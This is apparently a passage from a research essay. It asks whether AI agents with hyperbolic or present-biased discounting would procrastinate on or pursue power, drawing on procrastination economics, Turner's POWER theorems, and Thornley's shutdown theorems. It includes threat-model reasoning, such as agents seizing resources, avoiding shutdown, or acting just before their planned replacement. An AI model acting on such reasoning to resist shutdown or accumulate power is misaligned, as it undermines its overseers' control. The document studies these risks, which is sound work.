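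Lattimore and Hutter prove that such plans exist in a much wider class of problems. They first ignore all rewards after step T and solve this finite version backwards, finding the last self's best action, then the best action of the self before it, and so on. They then let T grow. The solutions may keep changing, but each step allows only finitely many actions and observations, so some infinite sequence of solutions agrees on more and more of the early steps. These solutions converge on a plan for the endless problem. Rewards beyond the cutoff count for less and less as T grows, so no self can gain by departing from this plan.

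The six-step project shows why the proof has to pick out a series of solutions. As the cutoff moves later one step at a time, the starting step in the finite version's solution cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Taking every fourth solution therefore gives a series that converges to one of the four equilibria, and which one depends on where the series begins. The theorem does not cover this example, because it requires the discounted value of the far future to shrink to zero, and an endless income of 4 has an infinite total under the weight 1/(1+t). However, readers can check the four equilibria directly from the table.

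Real agents may fall between full naivety and full sophistication. O'Donoghue and Rabin model a partially naive person, who expects to be present-biased in the future but underestimates how strongly. Suppose the agent with the six-step project tolerates a wait of three steps but believes that its later selves will tolerate only two. It then expects any delay to last at most three steps, which it always finds acceptable, so it never starts. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that any degree of naivety leads to endless delay in some situations. In any given situation, though, a small enough error usually does no harm.

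A naive agent might also learn from its record. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that a person who repeatedly breaks the same plan may eventually stop believing in it, but they suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply it to other tasks. An artificial agent with a complete log of its plans and actions could perhaps learn faster. An agent that foresees the delay may also avoid it, for example by following a personal rule or paying for an outside commitment.

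### Artificial agents that never begin

Lattimore and Hutter give a more extreme example with a constant-horizon agent, which cares equally about the current reward and the next one and not at all about anything later. At each step, the agent can either take a one-time reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step the agent prefers to wait and take 2/3 at the second, but when the second step comes it prefers to wait for 3/4. It keeps waiting in this way and never receives any reward.

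An exponential agent in the same situation may wait because the terms improve, but it picks a finite date and keeps to it. A sophisticated constant-horizon agent is willing to wait one step, and Lattimore and Hutter found exactly two equilibria for it. In one, it is ready to collect its reward at every odd step, which yields 1/2. In the other, it is ready at every even step, which yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between the equilibria, since it moves first, and would do best to choose the second.

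Constant horizons are common in practice. Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter note that such programs seldom seem seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting. Whether an agent with this flaw puts off gaining power therefore depends on the opportunities it meets.

Lamont and colleagues reported similar behavior from a simulated hyperbolic agent that could choose between 4 at once and 1,000 at the sixth step. They tried values of k from 1.0 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2. At k = 1.8, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take one small reward and then go for the large one. It never went for the large one, so it earned 792 instead of a possible 33,000.

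The formula printed in the paper does not produce this result. At k = 1.8, a reward five steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + 1.8 × 5), or 1/10, so starting at once is worth about 100. Taking the 4 first and then starting is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89. By the same calculation, the agent should have started at once at every setting the researchers tried. With their ten-step planning horizon, it would begin to delay only when k reached about 8.

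The reported pattern is also backwards. A larger k should make the agent less far-sighted, but the agent took only small rewards when k was below 1.8 and pursued the large one when k was above 1.8. The program may have used a different formula, or the approximate search may have valued the options incorrectly. The run does show an artificial agent renewing and breaking the same plan 200 times, but it is poor evidence that hyperbolic discounting was the cause. The worked example is a better basis for the argument, because anyone can check its arithmetic.

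### More important goals can mean longer delays

The published version of *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2001) argues that people who can choose among several tasks may put off important goals more than unimportant ones, so higher stakes may not stop an agent from procrastinating. People choose a task for its long-run benefit, but whether they do it today depends mainly on how its immediate burden compares with the benefit they would lose by a short delay. A more important goal can lead them to plan a more ambitious task, which they are more likely to put off.

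The 2000 working paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrates this with a naive quasi-hyperbolic agent whose β is 0.6. The agent can do only one of two tasks, and only once. The first is free and yields 11 in every later period, and the second costs 40 and yields 20 in every later period. With δ = 0.8, the agent does the free task immediately.

If δ rises to 0.9, the agent becomes more patient and the costly task looks better. Doing it now is worth 68, compared with 59.4 for the free task. But planning to do the costly task in the next period is worth 75.6, so the agent waits forever. It was better off when it was less patient, because it then completed a task. Doubling both tasks' benefits while keeping δ at 0.8 also leads to endless delay. Doubling them again ends the delay, because each period of waiting then gives up too much benefit.

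O'Donoghue and Rabin also proved a more general result about tasks into which an agent could usefully put unlimited effort, but where the return on extra effort eventually falls towards zero. An agent with any degree of naivety will procrastinate on such a task if its δ is close enough to 1. Gaining power may well be a task of this kind, since an agent can nearly always gain more, often with diminishing returns. If so, an agent with an extra bias for the present and great long-run patience could plan very large schemes and never start any of them. This is perhaps the best argument for expecting delay from an agent that cares a lot about the distant future.

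The result depends on the agent being naive and having a choice of tasks. A sophisticated agent does not procrastinate in this way. With only one task available, a fully naive agent is less likely to put it off when the agent is more patient or the benefits are larger. If the list of tasks includes one with the highest possible benefit, the agent will always act once all the benefits are made large enough.

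### How much the delay can cost

Present-biased agents may keep waiting even as their goal becomes harder to reach. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) modeled this with a graph in which one-way links, each with a cost, connect stages of progress. A naive agent looks for the route to its goal with the lowest total cost, counting the first link at full cost and multiplying every later cost by β. It takes one link, then plans again from the new point.

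Their model builds on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who had to mail a package and for months planned each day to send it the next day. In Kleinberg and Oren's harshest version, waiting takes no effort, but the effort needed to finish is multiplied by μ at each step. An agent that could finish now with 1 unit of effort compares this with βμ, the discounted effort of finishing at the next step. If μ is less than 1/β, the agent waits, and it keeps waiting at every later step until it no longer can. Finishing after n steps takes μⁿ units of effort, compared with 1 at the start.

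With β = 0.5, the agent will put off a task even when its cost nearly doubles at every step. If the cost grows by a factor of 1.9 per step, ten steps of delay multiply it by about 613. An agent facing rivals that grow stronger, or safeguards that improve, could therefore keep waiting while its chances get worse. However, the model assumes that the agent must eventually reach the goal. If it can give up, it does so once the cost it perceives exceeds the discounted reward.

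Kleinberg and Oren define the cost ratio as the cost the agent incurs divided by the lowest possible cost. They proved that this ratio can grow exponentially with the size of the graph only if the graph contains a large copy of Akerlof's problem, with a long chain of points that each have a separate path to the goal. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirms their conjecture that this structure is the worst case. Losses of this size therefore require many successive opportunities to put off the same thing, so an agent that gets only a few chances to gain power cannot lose nearly as much by waiting.

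*Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) proved that the cost ratio can also change greatly depending on how an agent chooses between options it considers equally good. The paper proposed a model in which the agent picks at random among its best options. If the six-step project took only five steps, starting now and starting tomorrow would both be worth 20.7. An agent that always resolved this tie by waiting would never start, while one that tossed a coin would probably start within a few steps.

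### Cheap first steps

An agent that puts off a whole project may still begin one whose first part is easy. If someone else did the first two steps of the six-step project, the agent would start the remaining four immediately and finish them. An agent that seems uninterested in a long scheme may therefore take it up after a small change in circumstances.

An easy first step can also lead an agent to start a project it won't finish. In an example by Kleinberg and Oren, an agent with β = 0.5 must put in 1 unit of effort and later 4 more to get a reward worth 7. At the start, it halves the later effort and the reward, so the project seems to take 3 units of effort for a reward of 3.5, and it completes the first step. The second step then takes 4 units of immediate effort for a reward that still seems worth 3.5, so the agent gives up.

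*Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) analyzes projects with two stages, which pay a benefit v in every period after the second stage is complete. If δ is almost 1 and the agent is fully naive, putting off a stage that costs c reduces its perceived cost by (1−β)c, but the agent loses one period's benefit, which it values at βv. The agent therefore puts the stage off if (1−β)c is greater than βv. With β = 0.6 and v = 10, it puts off any stage that costs more than 15 and does any stage that costs less.

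Suppose the two stages take 24 units of effort in total. If each takes 12, the agent completes the project. If the first takes 20 and the second 4, it never starts. If the first takes 4 and the second 20, it completes the first stage and then puts off the second forever. A time-consistent agent either completes the project without delay or never starts it. O'Donoghue and Rabin also found that naive people who can choose how to divide the work will leave as much as possible for the second stage, which makes them more likely to start and less likely to finish.

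In their model, the first stage is worthless by itself. Half-finished attempts to gain power may be more useful, since the agent can use any money, computing capacity or access to other systems it has gained for many other purposes. An agent that starts many plans and finishes none could still become fairly powerful.

### Deadlines

A deadline can end even a naive agent's delay. If the agent has one last chance to start the six-step project, it can no longer plan to start tomorrow. It values starting at 17.2 and never starting at 10.4, so it starts.

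O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show how much a person can lose by putting off a task until its deadline. In their example, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. She values the films at 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and her β is 0.5. If she is naive, she keeps planning to write the report the following week and ends up missing the best film. If she is sophisticated, she sees on the second Saturday that she would miss the best film if she delayed further, so she writes the report then and misses the film worth 5. A time-consistent person would write it on the first Saturday.

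A single final deadline may come too late. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week's work costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and passing the course is worth 16. With β = 0.5, she does neither project in the first week, and in the second she decides to leave both for the third. In the third week, doing both would cost 9 and the reward seems worth only 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she completes both.

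O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Incentives for procrastinators*, studied an employer who wants a task done efficiently but does not know how burdensome the task will be for the worker on a given day. They found that the best available incentives for procrastinators typically punish delay more heavily as time passes.

The date of an artificial agent's planned replacement could serve as a deadline. If the agent knows when its last opportunity to gain power will be, years of inaction do not show that it will stay inactive. The six-step example suggests that it might act at the last moment when doing so would still benefit it.

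### Power that pays at once

Some forms of power, such as a password that makes today's work easier or a loan that the agent can spend today, bring immediate benefits. The argument for delay does not apply to these, because present bias makes an agent take immediate rewards too early.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show this by changing the film example. The person now has a coupon for one of the four films and no report to write. If she is time-consistent, she waits for the film worth 13. If she is naive, she plans to wait for it but uses the coupon on the third Saturday for the film worth 8, because that film is immediate and the later one seems worth only 6.5.

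The sophisticated person does worst. She knows that she would take the 8 on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare an immediate 5 with the 8 discounted to 4, and take the 5. She foresees this too, so on the first Saturday she compares an immediate 3 with the 5 discounted to 2.5, and sees the worst film. Foresight shortens the delay when the costs come first, but here it makes her act even sooner. A sophisticated agent might therefore seize a little immediately useful power when waiting would have brought it much more.

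## The view that inconsistent agents can still accumulate without limit

A sophisticated agent that faces a temptation only once can bind itself in advance or give in. If it expects to face the temptation repeatedly, it can also treat today's choice as a precedent, so that giving in now risks giving in to the later ones too. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, explains willpower this way. Economists have since shown that rules of this kind can let an inconsistent agent build up assets forever if it starts with enough.

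### One choice or a whole series

The hyperbolic agent from earlier, with k = 1, takes 16 now over 30 tomorrow. Suppose it gets this offer every week for five weeks and has to make all five choices today.

| Week | Value today of the 16 | Value today of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Total | 20.35 | 22.51 |

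The agent now chooses to wait every time. It prefers the 16 only in the first week, when that prize is immediate, and its preference for the larger prize in the other weeks outweighs this. A series of two weeks would be enough. The sum of hyperbolic weights grows without limit as weeks are added, so a long enough series favors waiting whenever the later prize is larger. If the smaller prize were 20, the series would need to be about 40 weeks long.

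An exponential agent with δ = 0.5 also values the first pair at 16 and 15, but it ranks every later pair the same way, so it prefers the smaller prizes no matter how long the series is.

Ainslie argues that quasi-hyperbolic agents gain little from bundling choices unless they are already patient in the long run. With β = 0.6 and a daily δ of 0.8, taking 16 today beats waiting a day for 30 by 1.6, and bundling in the same choice for every later week adds only 1.27 in favor of waiting. If δ is 0.99 and the smaller prize is 20, taking it today is better by 2.18, but bundling in just the second week's choice adds 5.42 in favor of waiting.

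Bundling does not seem to depend on language or culture. Ainslie and a colleague let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. The rats chose the larger amount more often when one choice applied to the next three trials.

### A lapse as evidence

Outside an experiment, an agent rarely has to make all its choices at once. It could take the 16 today and plan to wait in the other four weeks. It values that plan at 23.51, more than the 22.51 from waiting every time. Next week it could make another exception for the same reason.

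In Ainslie's theory, an agent resists giving in because it is unsure what it will do later and uses its present behavior to predict it. If it gives in today, it has less reason to expect to resist next week, and so less reason to try. Waiting today is worth 1 less to the agent than giving in, while the four later weeks are worth 3.17 more if it always waits than if it always gives in. It should therefore wait if it thinks a lapse today would raise the chance of lapsing in all the later weeks by at least 32 percentage points. A personal rule is a policy that an agent keeps for this reason.

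Ainslie compares the agent's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. Unlike a player who retaliates, a later self responds to a lapse by losing confidence that the rule will hold, and so loses its reason to make a sacrifice.

In one thought experiment, a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Resisting then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Her choice today seems to matter only if her later choices are still in doubt.

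Personal rules work best when it is clear what counts as a lapse. Ainslie notes that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, but only about 5% of overweight dieters keep their weight down long term. Smokers and drinkers can stop completely, while dieters have to eat something and can always find a reason for an exception.

### Other explanations of willpower

Other researchers explain willpower without self-prediction. Some philosophers hold that a resolute person does not reopen a settled plan. Some psychologists compare willpower to a muscle that tires, and others think people learn that whole patterns of behavior are more rewarding than isolated choices. Several economists have modeled a far-sighted self that restrains a short-sighted one, with some loss of utility.

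Ainslie replies that people can reconsider a plan in the middle of a temptation and still keep it. He also points out that expecting a hard task weakens self-control as much as having done one, which exhaustion cannot explain. He thinks learning the value of a pattern would not enforce a resolution, and that the economists do not explain where the far-sighted self gets its strength. These are real gaps in the rival theories, but it does not follow that self-prediction fills them.

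The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello. Students made five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Those who made all five choices at once chose the larger sums much more often than those who made them one at a time. A third group also chose one at a time, but the researchers told them that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones. This group chose the larger sums more often than the second group but less often than the first.

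Ainslie's theory predicts this, but the students may have taken the remark as advice to be consistent. In a similar study, the same remark made smokers more patient but not non-smokers. Ainslie concedes that direct evidence is hard to get and that the best argument for his theory may be its simplicity.

### A saver with a credit limit

Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, asked whether poverty could undermine people's ability to control their own spending. *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2013), the working-paper version, sets out the model. A saver with assets A spends c, and the rest grows by a factor α, so next period's assets are α(A − c). The saver is quasi-hyperbolic and values a plan at

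u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …].

The utility function u(c) = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) makes preferences independent of scale, so doubling all spending does not change how the saver ranks its plans. The economists also assume that αδ is greater than 1, which means a time-consistent saver (β = 1) would keep growing richer from any starting point.

The saver's assets include the present value of its future income. A credit limit stops it from borrowing against all of that income, so its assets can't fall below a floor, B. This floor is the only feature of the model that affects rich and poor savers differently.

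Bernheim and colleagues treat personal rules as subgame-perfect equilibria in which saving can depend on the agent's whole history. Most earlier work considered only plans that depend on current assets, which rules out almost all personal rules. *Supplement to “Poverty and Self-Control”* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) shows how much this matters in its main numerical example, where α is 1.3 and δ is 0.8. An agent whose plans depend only on current assets can accumulate if β is above about 0.83, and simulations suggest that it can't below that. With personal rules, an agent with β = 0.4 can accumulate if its assets are above 3.47 when the floor is 0.5.

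The main theorem covers agents that can accumulate from some levels of assets but not from others. If such an agent's assets start close enough to the floor, every equilibrium runs them down to the floor. If they start high enough, some equilibrium lets them grow without limit. An agent with a high enough β can accumulate from any starting level, and one with a low enough β can accumulate from none.

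Bernheim and colleagues did not prove that the two levels coincide, so there may be a range between them where the agent neither falls into the trap nor accumulates forever. Earlier simulations in *Self-Control, Saving, and the Low Asset Trap* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 1999) had a single threshold.

### The threat behind the rule

A personal rule needs a penalty that the agent will carry out. In this model, the harshest credible penalty for a lapse is that the agent overspends for one more period and then returns to the best available plan, or one very close to it.

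For example, suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Tomorrow's self can overspend, for a utility of 10 at once and 20 later, or show restraint, for 6 at once and 28 later. It values both options at 20, so it is willing to overspend. Today's self discounts all of these rewards by β because they lie in the future. It values overspending at 0.5 × 30 = 15 and restraint at 0.5 × 34 = 17, so it has a reason to avoid setting off the penalty.

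The agent might still be tempted to cancel the penalty when the time came. Ainslie, as Bernheim and colleagues discuss, answers that people can revise a personal rule only in advance. A man who has resolved to shine his shoes before breakfast can change the rule ahead of time, but not when he is about to shine them. A penalty that lasts one period fits this restriction, because the agent has already returned to its best plan by the time a revision could take effect.

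Economists disagree about why a lapse changes later behavior. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, and later Nageeb Ali, treat a lapse as evidence from which a person learns about herself. Bernheim and colleagues treat the consequences of a lapse as deliberately arranged by the agent. An artificial agent that knew its own preferences exactly would learn nothing about them from a lapse, but it could still follow a rule that sets consequences for lapses.

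### Why more assets make self-control easier

The supplement includes a simpler model in which an agent can only multiply or divide its assets by a fixed factor each period, and can't go below the floor. Suppose the agent expects that if it ever fails to save, it will run its assets down to the floor and stay there. How high must β be for this threat to keep it saving? With a factor of 1.05, σ = 0.5 and the same α and δ as before, the supplement's formula gives these values:

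| Steps above the floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest β that keeps the agent saving | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

An agent with β = 0.6 would give in at one or two steps above the floor but would save from the third step on. The sacrifice of saving for one period and the benefit of growing forever both rise in proportion to the agent's wealth, but the loss it would suffer from a lapse rises faster. Close to the floor, the credit limit would stop the decline almost at once, so the agent has little to fear. Further up, a lapse would start a long decline, and the agent would lose more relative to what it has.

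This explanation is incomplete in the full model, where the agent can choose any level of spending. Bernheim and colleagues found that the worst credible penalty sometimes becomes abruptly milder as assets rise. They therefore proved the theorem by showing instead that any level of assets S the agent can maintain forever acts like a new floor. If B is the original floor and a plan works at assets A, a copy scaled up by S/B works at A × S/B.

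Suppose the agent could accumulate from just above the true floor, but its growth first stalled at some higher level S. Because it could maintain S, the scaled-up plan would also let it accumulate from just above S, which contradicts the assumption that growth stalled there. So if accumulation fails anywhere, it must fail just above the true floor.

At higher asset levels, the agent can threaten to drop temporarily below S, which it cannot do near the true floor. This harsher penalty supports more saving and creates a band of asset levels from which the agent's assets can grow. Scaled-up copies of the band eventually overlap, so above some point the agent can accumulate from every level.

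### Credit and locked savings

Only the ratio of assets to the floor matters in this model, so easier credit, which lowers the floor, can help an agent save. In the numerical example, halving the floor from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve the threshold from 3.47 to about 1.74, so an agent with assets of 2 could begin to accumulate. Agents still below the threshold would fall further into debt. Laibson suggested that easier credit helped reduce American saving, but he considered only plans that depend on current assets.

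Locking money away raises the floor, which can undermine saving. If the agent raised its floor from 0.5 to 1, its threshold would double to 6.94, and an agent with assets of 5 could no longer sustain the rule that had kept it saving. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that outside commitment devices are most useful to agents with few assets, and that richer agents have reason to avoid them. In their simulations with changing spending needs, an account that locked savings until they reached a target and then released everything worked better than one that stayed locked.

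If the agent's needs are predictable, it can solve the problem at every level of assets just by committing to its saving one period in advance. An artificial agent that could fix its next action this way would need no personal rule and would have no threshold.

### From savings to power

Bernheim and colleagues wrote about household poverty and do not apply their result to artificial agents, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically and can reinvest money, computing capacity or access to other systems to gain more of the same. It may look harmless while it has little, because it uses up whatever it gets. It may then start to accumulate once it has more, even though its preferences have not changed.

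A time-consistent agent in the same model behaves the same way at every scale. It accumulates from any starting point if αδ > 1 and from none if αδ < 1. Tests with small budgets would therefore be more informative about that agent than about an inconsistent one.

The inference is stronger below the threshold, where every equilibrium leads down to the floor, than above it, where the theorem shows only that accumulation is possible. In the simpler model with the numbers used here, running assets down from any level is also an equilibrium for any β up to 0.85, so a rich agent might do that instead of accumulating.

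The theory does not determine which equilibrium an agent will choose. The equilibrium with the highest value involves unlimited growth, but that value is calculated without β, which the agent applies whenever it makes a choice. People may find workable rules by trial and error or by copying others. In one classic experiment, children copied the standards they had seen adults use for rewarding themselves. It is not clear how an artificial agent would settle on a rule.

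A personal rule also requires an open-ended future and foresight, which a naive agent lacks. If an agent knows when its last period will be, the rule can unravel backwards from that period, because the last self faces no later penalty for breaking it and earlier selves can foresee this. Bernheim and colleagues note that this need not happen if the agent always has some chance of continuing. A fixed shutdown date might therefore weaken a personal rule more than an uncertain one would.

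Finally, assets are not the same as power over others. The saver in the model earns the same return however rich it becomes, and nobody competes with it or takes its assets. An agent that seeks influence over people or other agents may meet more resistance as it grows, which would lower its return. With δ = 0.8, even a time-consistent saver stops accumulating if its return falls below 25% per period.

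## The view that the level of patience matters more than its shape

The saver needed a 25% return because it was impatient. With δ = 0.95 instead of 0.8, a time-consistent saver would keep accumulating at any return above about 5.3%. Cases like this suggest that how much power an agent seeks depends mainly on how much it cares about the future overall, and little on the shape of its discount curve. The best-known formal results on power seeking fit this view, since they represent patience with a single number.

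### Why most goals favor keeping options open

Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a fixed reward each time it visits one. A list of rewards, one per state, represents the agent's goal. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, δ) = ((1−δ)/δ) × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the discounted total from the best plan starting at s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front scales the remaining discount weights so that they add up to 1.

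Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room. From this first room it can move to a second, and it can stay in either room for as long as it likes. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The first room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Patience doesn't affect these figures, but it can affect POWER in other layouts. If the agent had to return to the first room after every step in the second, the first room's POWER would be close to 2/3 for a very impatient agent and 7/12 for a perfectly patient one.

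To find out which way the agent will go, we can count goals. Suppose the three states pay 3, 2 and 1 per step, in some order. (A goal can reward being shut down, like any other state.)

| Shutdown | First room | Second room | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Rooms |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Rooms if δ is above 0.5, shutdown if it is below |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Rooms |
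| 1 | 2 | 3 | Rooms |

Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the first room turns every goal that favors shutdown into a different goal that favors the rooms. No two goals turn into the same one, so the goals that favor shutdown can't be in the majority. This is the core of the symmetry argument, and it works for any three rewards. Patience affects how many goals favor the rooms. In the fourth row, the agent has to spend a step at a reward of 1 before it can collect 3, so four of the six goals favor the rooms if δ is above 0.5, and three do if it is below.

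### Impatient, patient and nearly patient agents

Turner and colleagues prove two results that hold at every discount rate. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most goals. If one action's options include a copy of another's, and certain conditions on what the agent can reach also hold, the first action is optimal for at least as many goals as the second.

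However, the copy has to match the original in its timing, and few environments meet that condition. Suppose the rooms lie at the end of a corridor that gives no reward, so that the agent reaches either room ten steps later than it would reach shutdown. If we keep the corridor's reward at 0 and reorder only the other three rewards, we get six goals. An agent with δ below about 0.90 chooses shutdown for all six, while an agent with δ above about 0.96 heads for the rooms for four of them.

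A perfectly patient agent (δ = 1) maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so a corridor of any finite length makes no difference to it. Turner and colleagues can therefore ignore timing and compare only the lasting arrangements that each branch allows, such as staying in one room or circling between two. They prove that most goals lead the agent to avoid staying in any one given state forever, as long as it has at least two other states to stay in. This result usually applies to shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most goals give a perfectly patient player a reason not to die, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

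There is less evidence about nearly patient agents. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with δ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at δ = 1 also does so when δ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether such actions are optimal for most goals at those values of δ. An action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most goals, because POWER is an average that a few goals with very high payoffs can raise. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that nearly patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

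Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that faces shutdown in a situation unlike its training. They assume that the agent has learned, at random, one of the goals that fit its training, and that shutdown gives reward only once, while the agent can revisit some other states indefinitely. If the agent's discounted number of visits to such a state would be greater than 1, swapping that state's reward with shutdown's turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that doesn't. With n states that meet this condition, at least n of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

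The agent's patience determines which states pass the test. A state that the agent can reach at the fifth step and then stay in passes if δ is above about 0.72. If the agent can't reach the state until the twentieth step, δ must be above about 0.89.

### Fixed weights that are not exponential

These theorems cover only exponential discounting, but judging from the published proofs, the swap seems to work without it. Suppose an agent gives the coming steps the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, with a finite total W, and keeps to them. The value of a plan is then the sum, over all states, of each state's reward multiplied by the total weight of the steps spent there. Swapping two states' rewards does not change the weights, so the counting argument still holds.

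In the fourth row of the table, shutdown is worth 2W and the rooms are worth w₁ + 3(W − w₁), so the agent prefers the rooms if w₁ is less than half of W. The next step's share of the total, w₁/W, is 1 − δ for an exponential agent. It is the same for a quasi-hyperbolic agent, because β multiplies every future weight and cancels out. Present bias therefore has no effect on this choice, which depends only on how much weight the agent gives the next step relative to everything after it.

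The extension requires the copy condition to also hold for policies that change over time. Turner and colleagues consider only agents that always act the same way in the same state, which is enough for exponential discounting. With other fixed weights, the best action in a state can depend on the date, as it does for the repaired hyperbolic agent, whose patience rises with age.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) provides some published support for this view. Tarsney's agent makes a finite series of choices and may value the final outcomes in any way, so its utility need not be a discounted sum. It counts as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely than not to pick an option that strictly widens this range. He assumes the agent is certain its utilities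 won't change, which fits an agent with fixed weights but not one whose weights slide.

A frozen hyperbola needs separate treatment because its weights have no finite total. We can still compare two plans by adding up their weighted rewards step by step and seeing which running total eventually stays ahead. By this test, the plan with the higher long-run average reward is better, whatever the value of k. An agent with frozen hyperbolic weights and an endless future would therefore choose between such plans as a perfectly patient agent does. If shutdown yields 2 and a room at the end of the corridor yields 3, an agent with k = 1 will go to the room if it expects the future to last more than about 650 steps. An exponential agent with δ = 0.95 will never go, so the shape of the curve matters a great deal in this case.

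### Agents that keep replanning

The symmetry argument compares complete plans and assumes that the agent will carry out the best one, but an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights may not do so.

A naive agent chooses each action as if it were committed to the plan that looks best today. The argument therefore applies to any single, irreversible choice the agent makes, such as the one at the fork, but not to where the agent will end up. If waiting at the fork also gave a small reward, the agent might keep waiting and never enter the rooms.

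A sophisticated agent takes account of what its later selves will do, and an extra option can lead them to choose something worse. Lattimore and Hutter's first player settles for 8 because its successor would pass up an outcome worth 9 for a worse one. POWER is calculated as if the agent could get the 9, so it overstates what such an agent can achieve, and the agent may prefer a position with less POWER.

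Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results from optimal agents to many "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that a change of goal can easily direct towards different outcomes. Replanning agents might be retargetable, but someone would have to prove it for each kind, and temptation is an obvious obstacle for sophisticated ones.

### How much an agent will pay to avoid shutdown

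Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, connects patience to shutdown without averaging over goals. He considers an agent that can try to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. His First Theorem gives conditions under which the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers the button unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers the button pressed. His Second Theorem suggests that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have a preference about the button too. His Third Theorem concerns what the agent will sacrifice to influence whether the button is pressed.

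The Third Theorem represents a history by the agent's utility at each step, followed by "shutdown" if someone presses the button. It has four general conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (completeness).
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It is indifferent between two histories that have the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown.

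The theorem also assumes some patience. The agent would accept e less utility at one step to get f more at the next. It would also turn down e more at the first step if this meant g less at the second.

To prove the theorem, Thornley compares the history in which j follows i with one in which shutdown follows i. By completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. If it prefers to continue, it must like i − e followed by j + f even better, so it would give up e to avoid shutdown. If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers i followed by shutdown to i + e followed by j − g, so it would give up e to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. A more patient agent will make the same sacrifice with a smaller f or g, or a larger sacrifice with the same f and g.

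Thornley's example is an agent whose utility at each step is the number of facts it discovers. It would rather discover 0 facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and 0 at the next. It is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for one more step without discoveries first. It therefore prefers 0 facts now and 101 at the next step to 50 now followed by immediate shutdown, so it will give up 50 facts now to keep running for one more productive step.

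In the example, the agent only needs to give the next step a weight above 50/101, or about 0.495. The exponential agent with δ = 0.5 and the hyperbolic agent with k = 1 both give it a weight of 0.5, which is just above the threshold, so the shape of their discount curves makes no difference.

Shape matters again if the sacrifice lies in the future. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 must give up 60 facts tomorrow to prevent a shutdown that would cost it 101 facts the day after. Today it values the sacrifice at 30 and the loss from shutdown at 33.7, so it plans to prevent the shutdown. Tomorrow it will value them at 60 and 50.5 and let the shutdown happen. The exponential agent with δ = 0.5 never plans to prevent it. Thornley's theorem describes preferences at a single moment, so when an agent's preferences shift, the theorem shows what the agent will plan but not always what it will do.

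An obvious remedy is to build less patient agents, but Thornley points out that an agent's patience limits how useful it can be.

### Matching a hyperbolic agent with an exponential one

To test whether the level of patience matters more than its shape, we need to compare two agents that are equally patient but whose time preferences differ in shape. We can choose such a pair in more than one way.

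Suppose an agent can give up reward now to keep a position that yields a reward of 1 at every step from 10 to 99. The most it will give up is the sum of its discount weights for those 90 steps. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1, this is 1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/100, or 2.26. The table compares this agent and a much more patient one with exponential agents matched to them in different ways.

| Agent | Highest price, k = 1 | Highest price, k = 0.01 |
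|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 2.26 | 60.0 |
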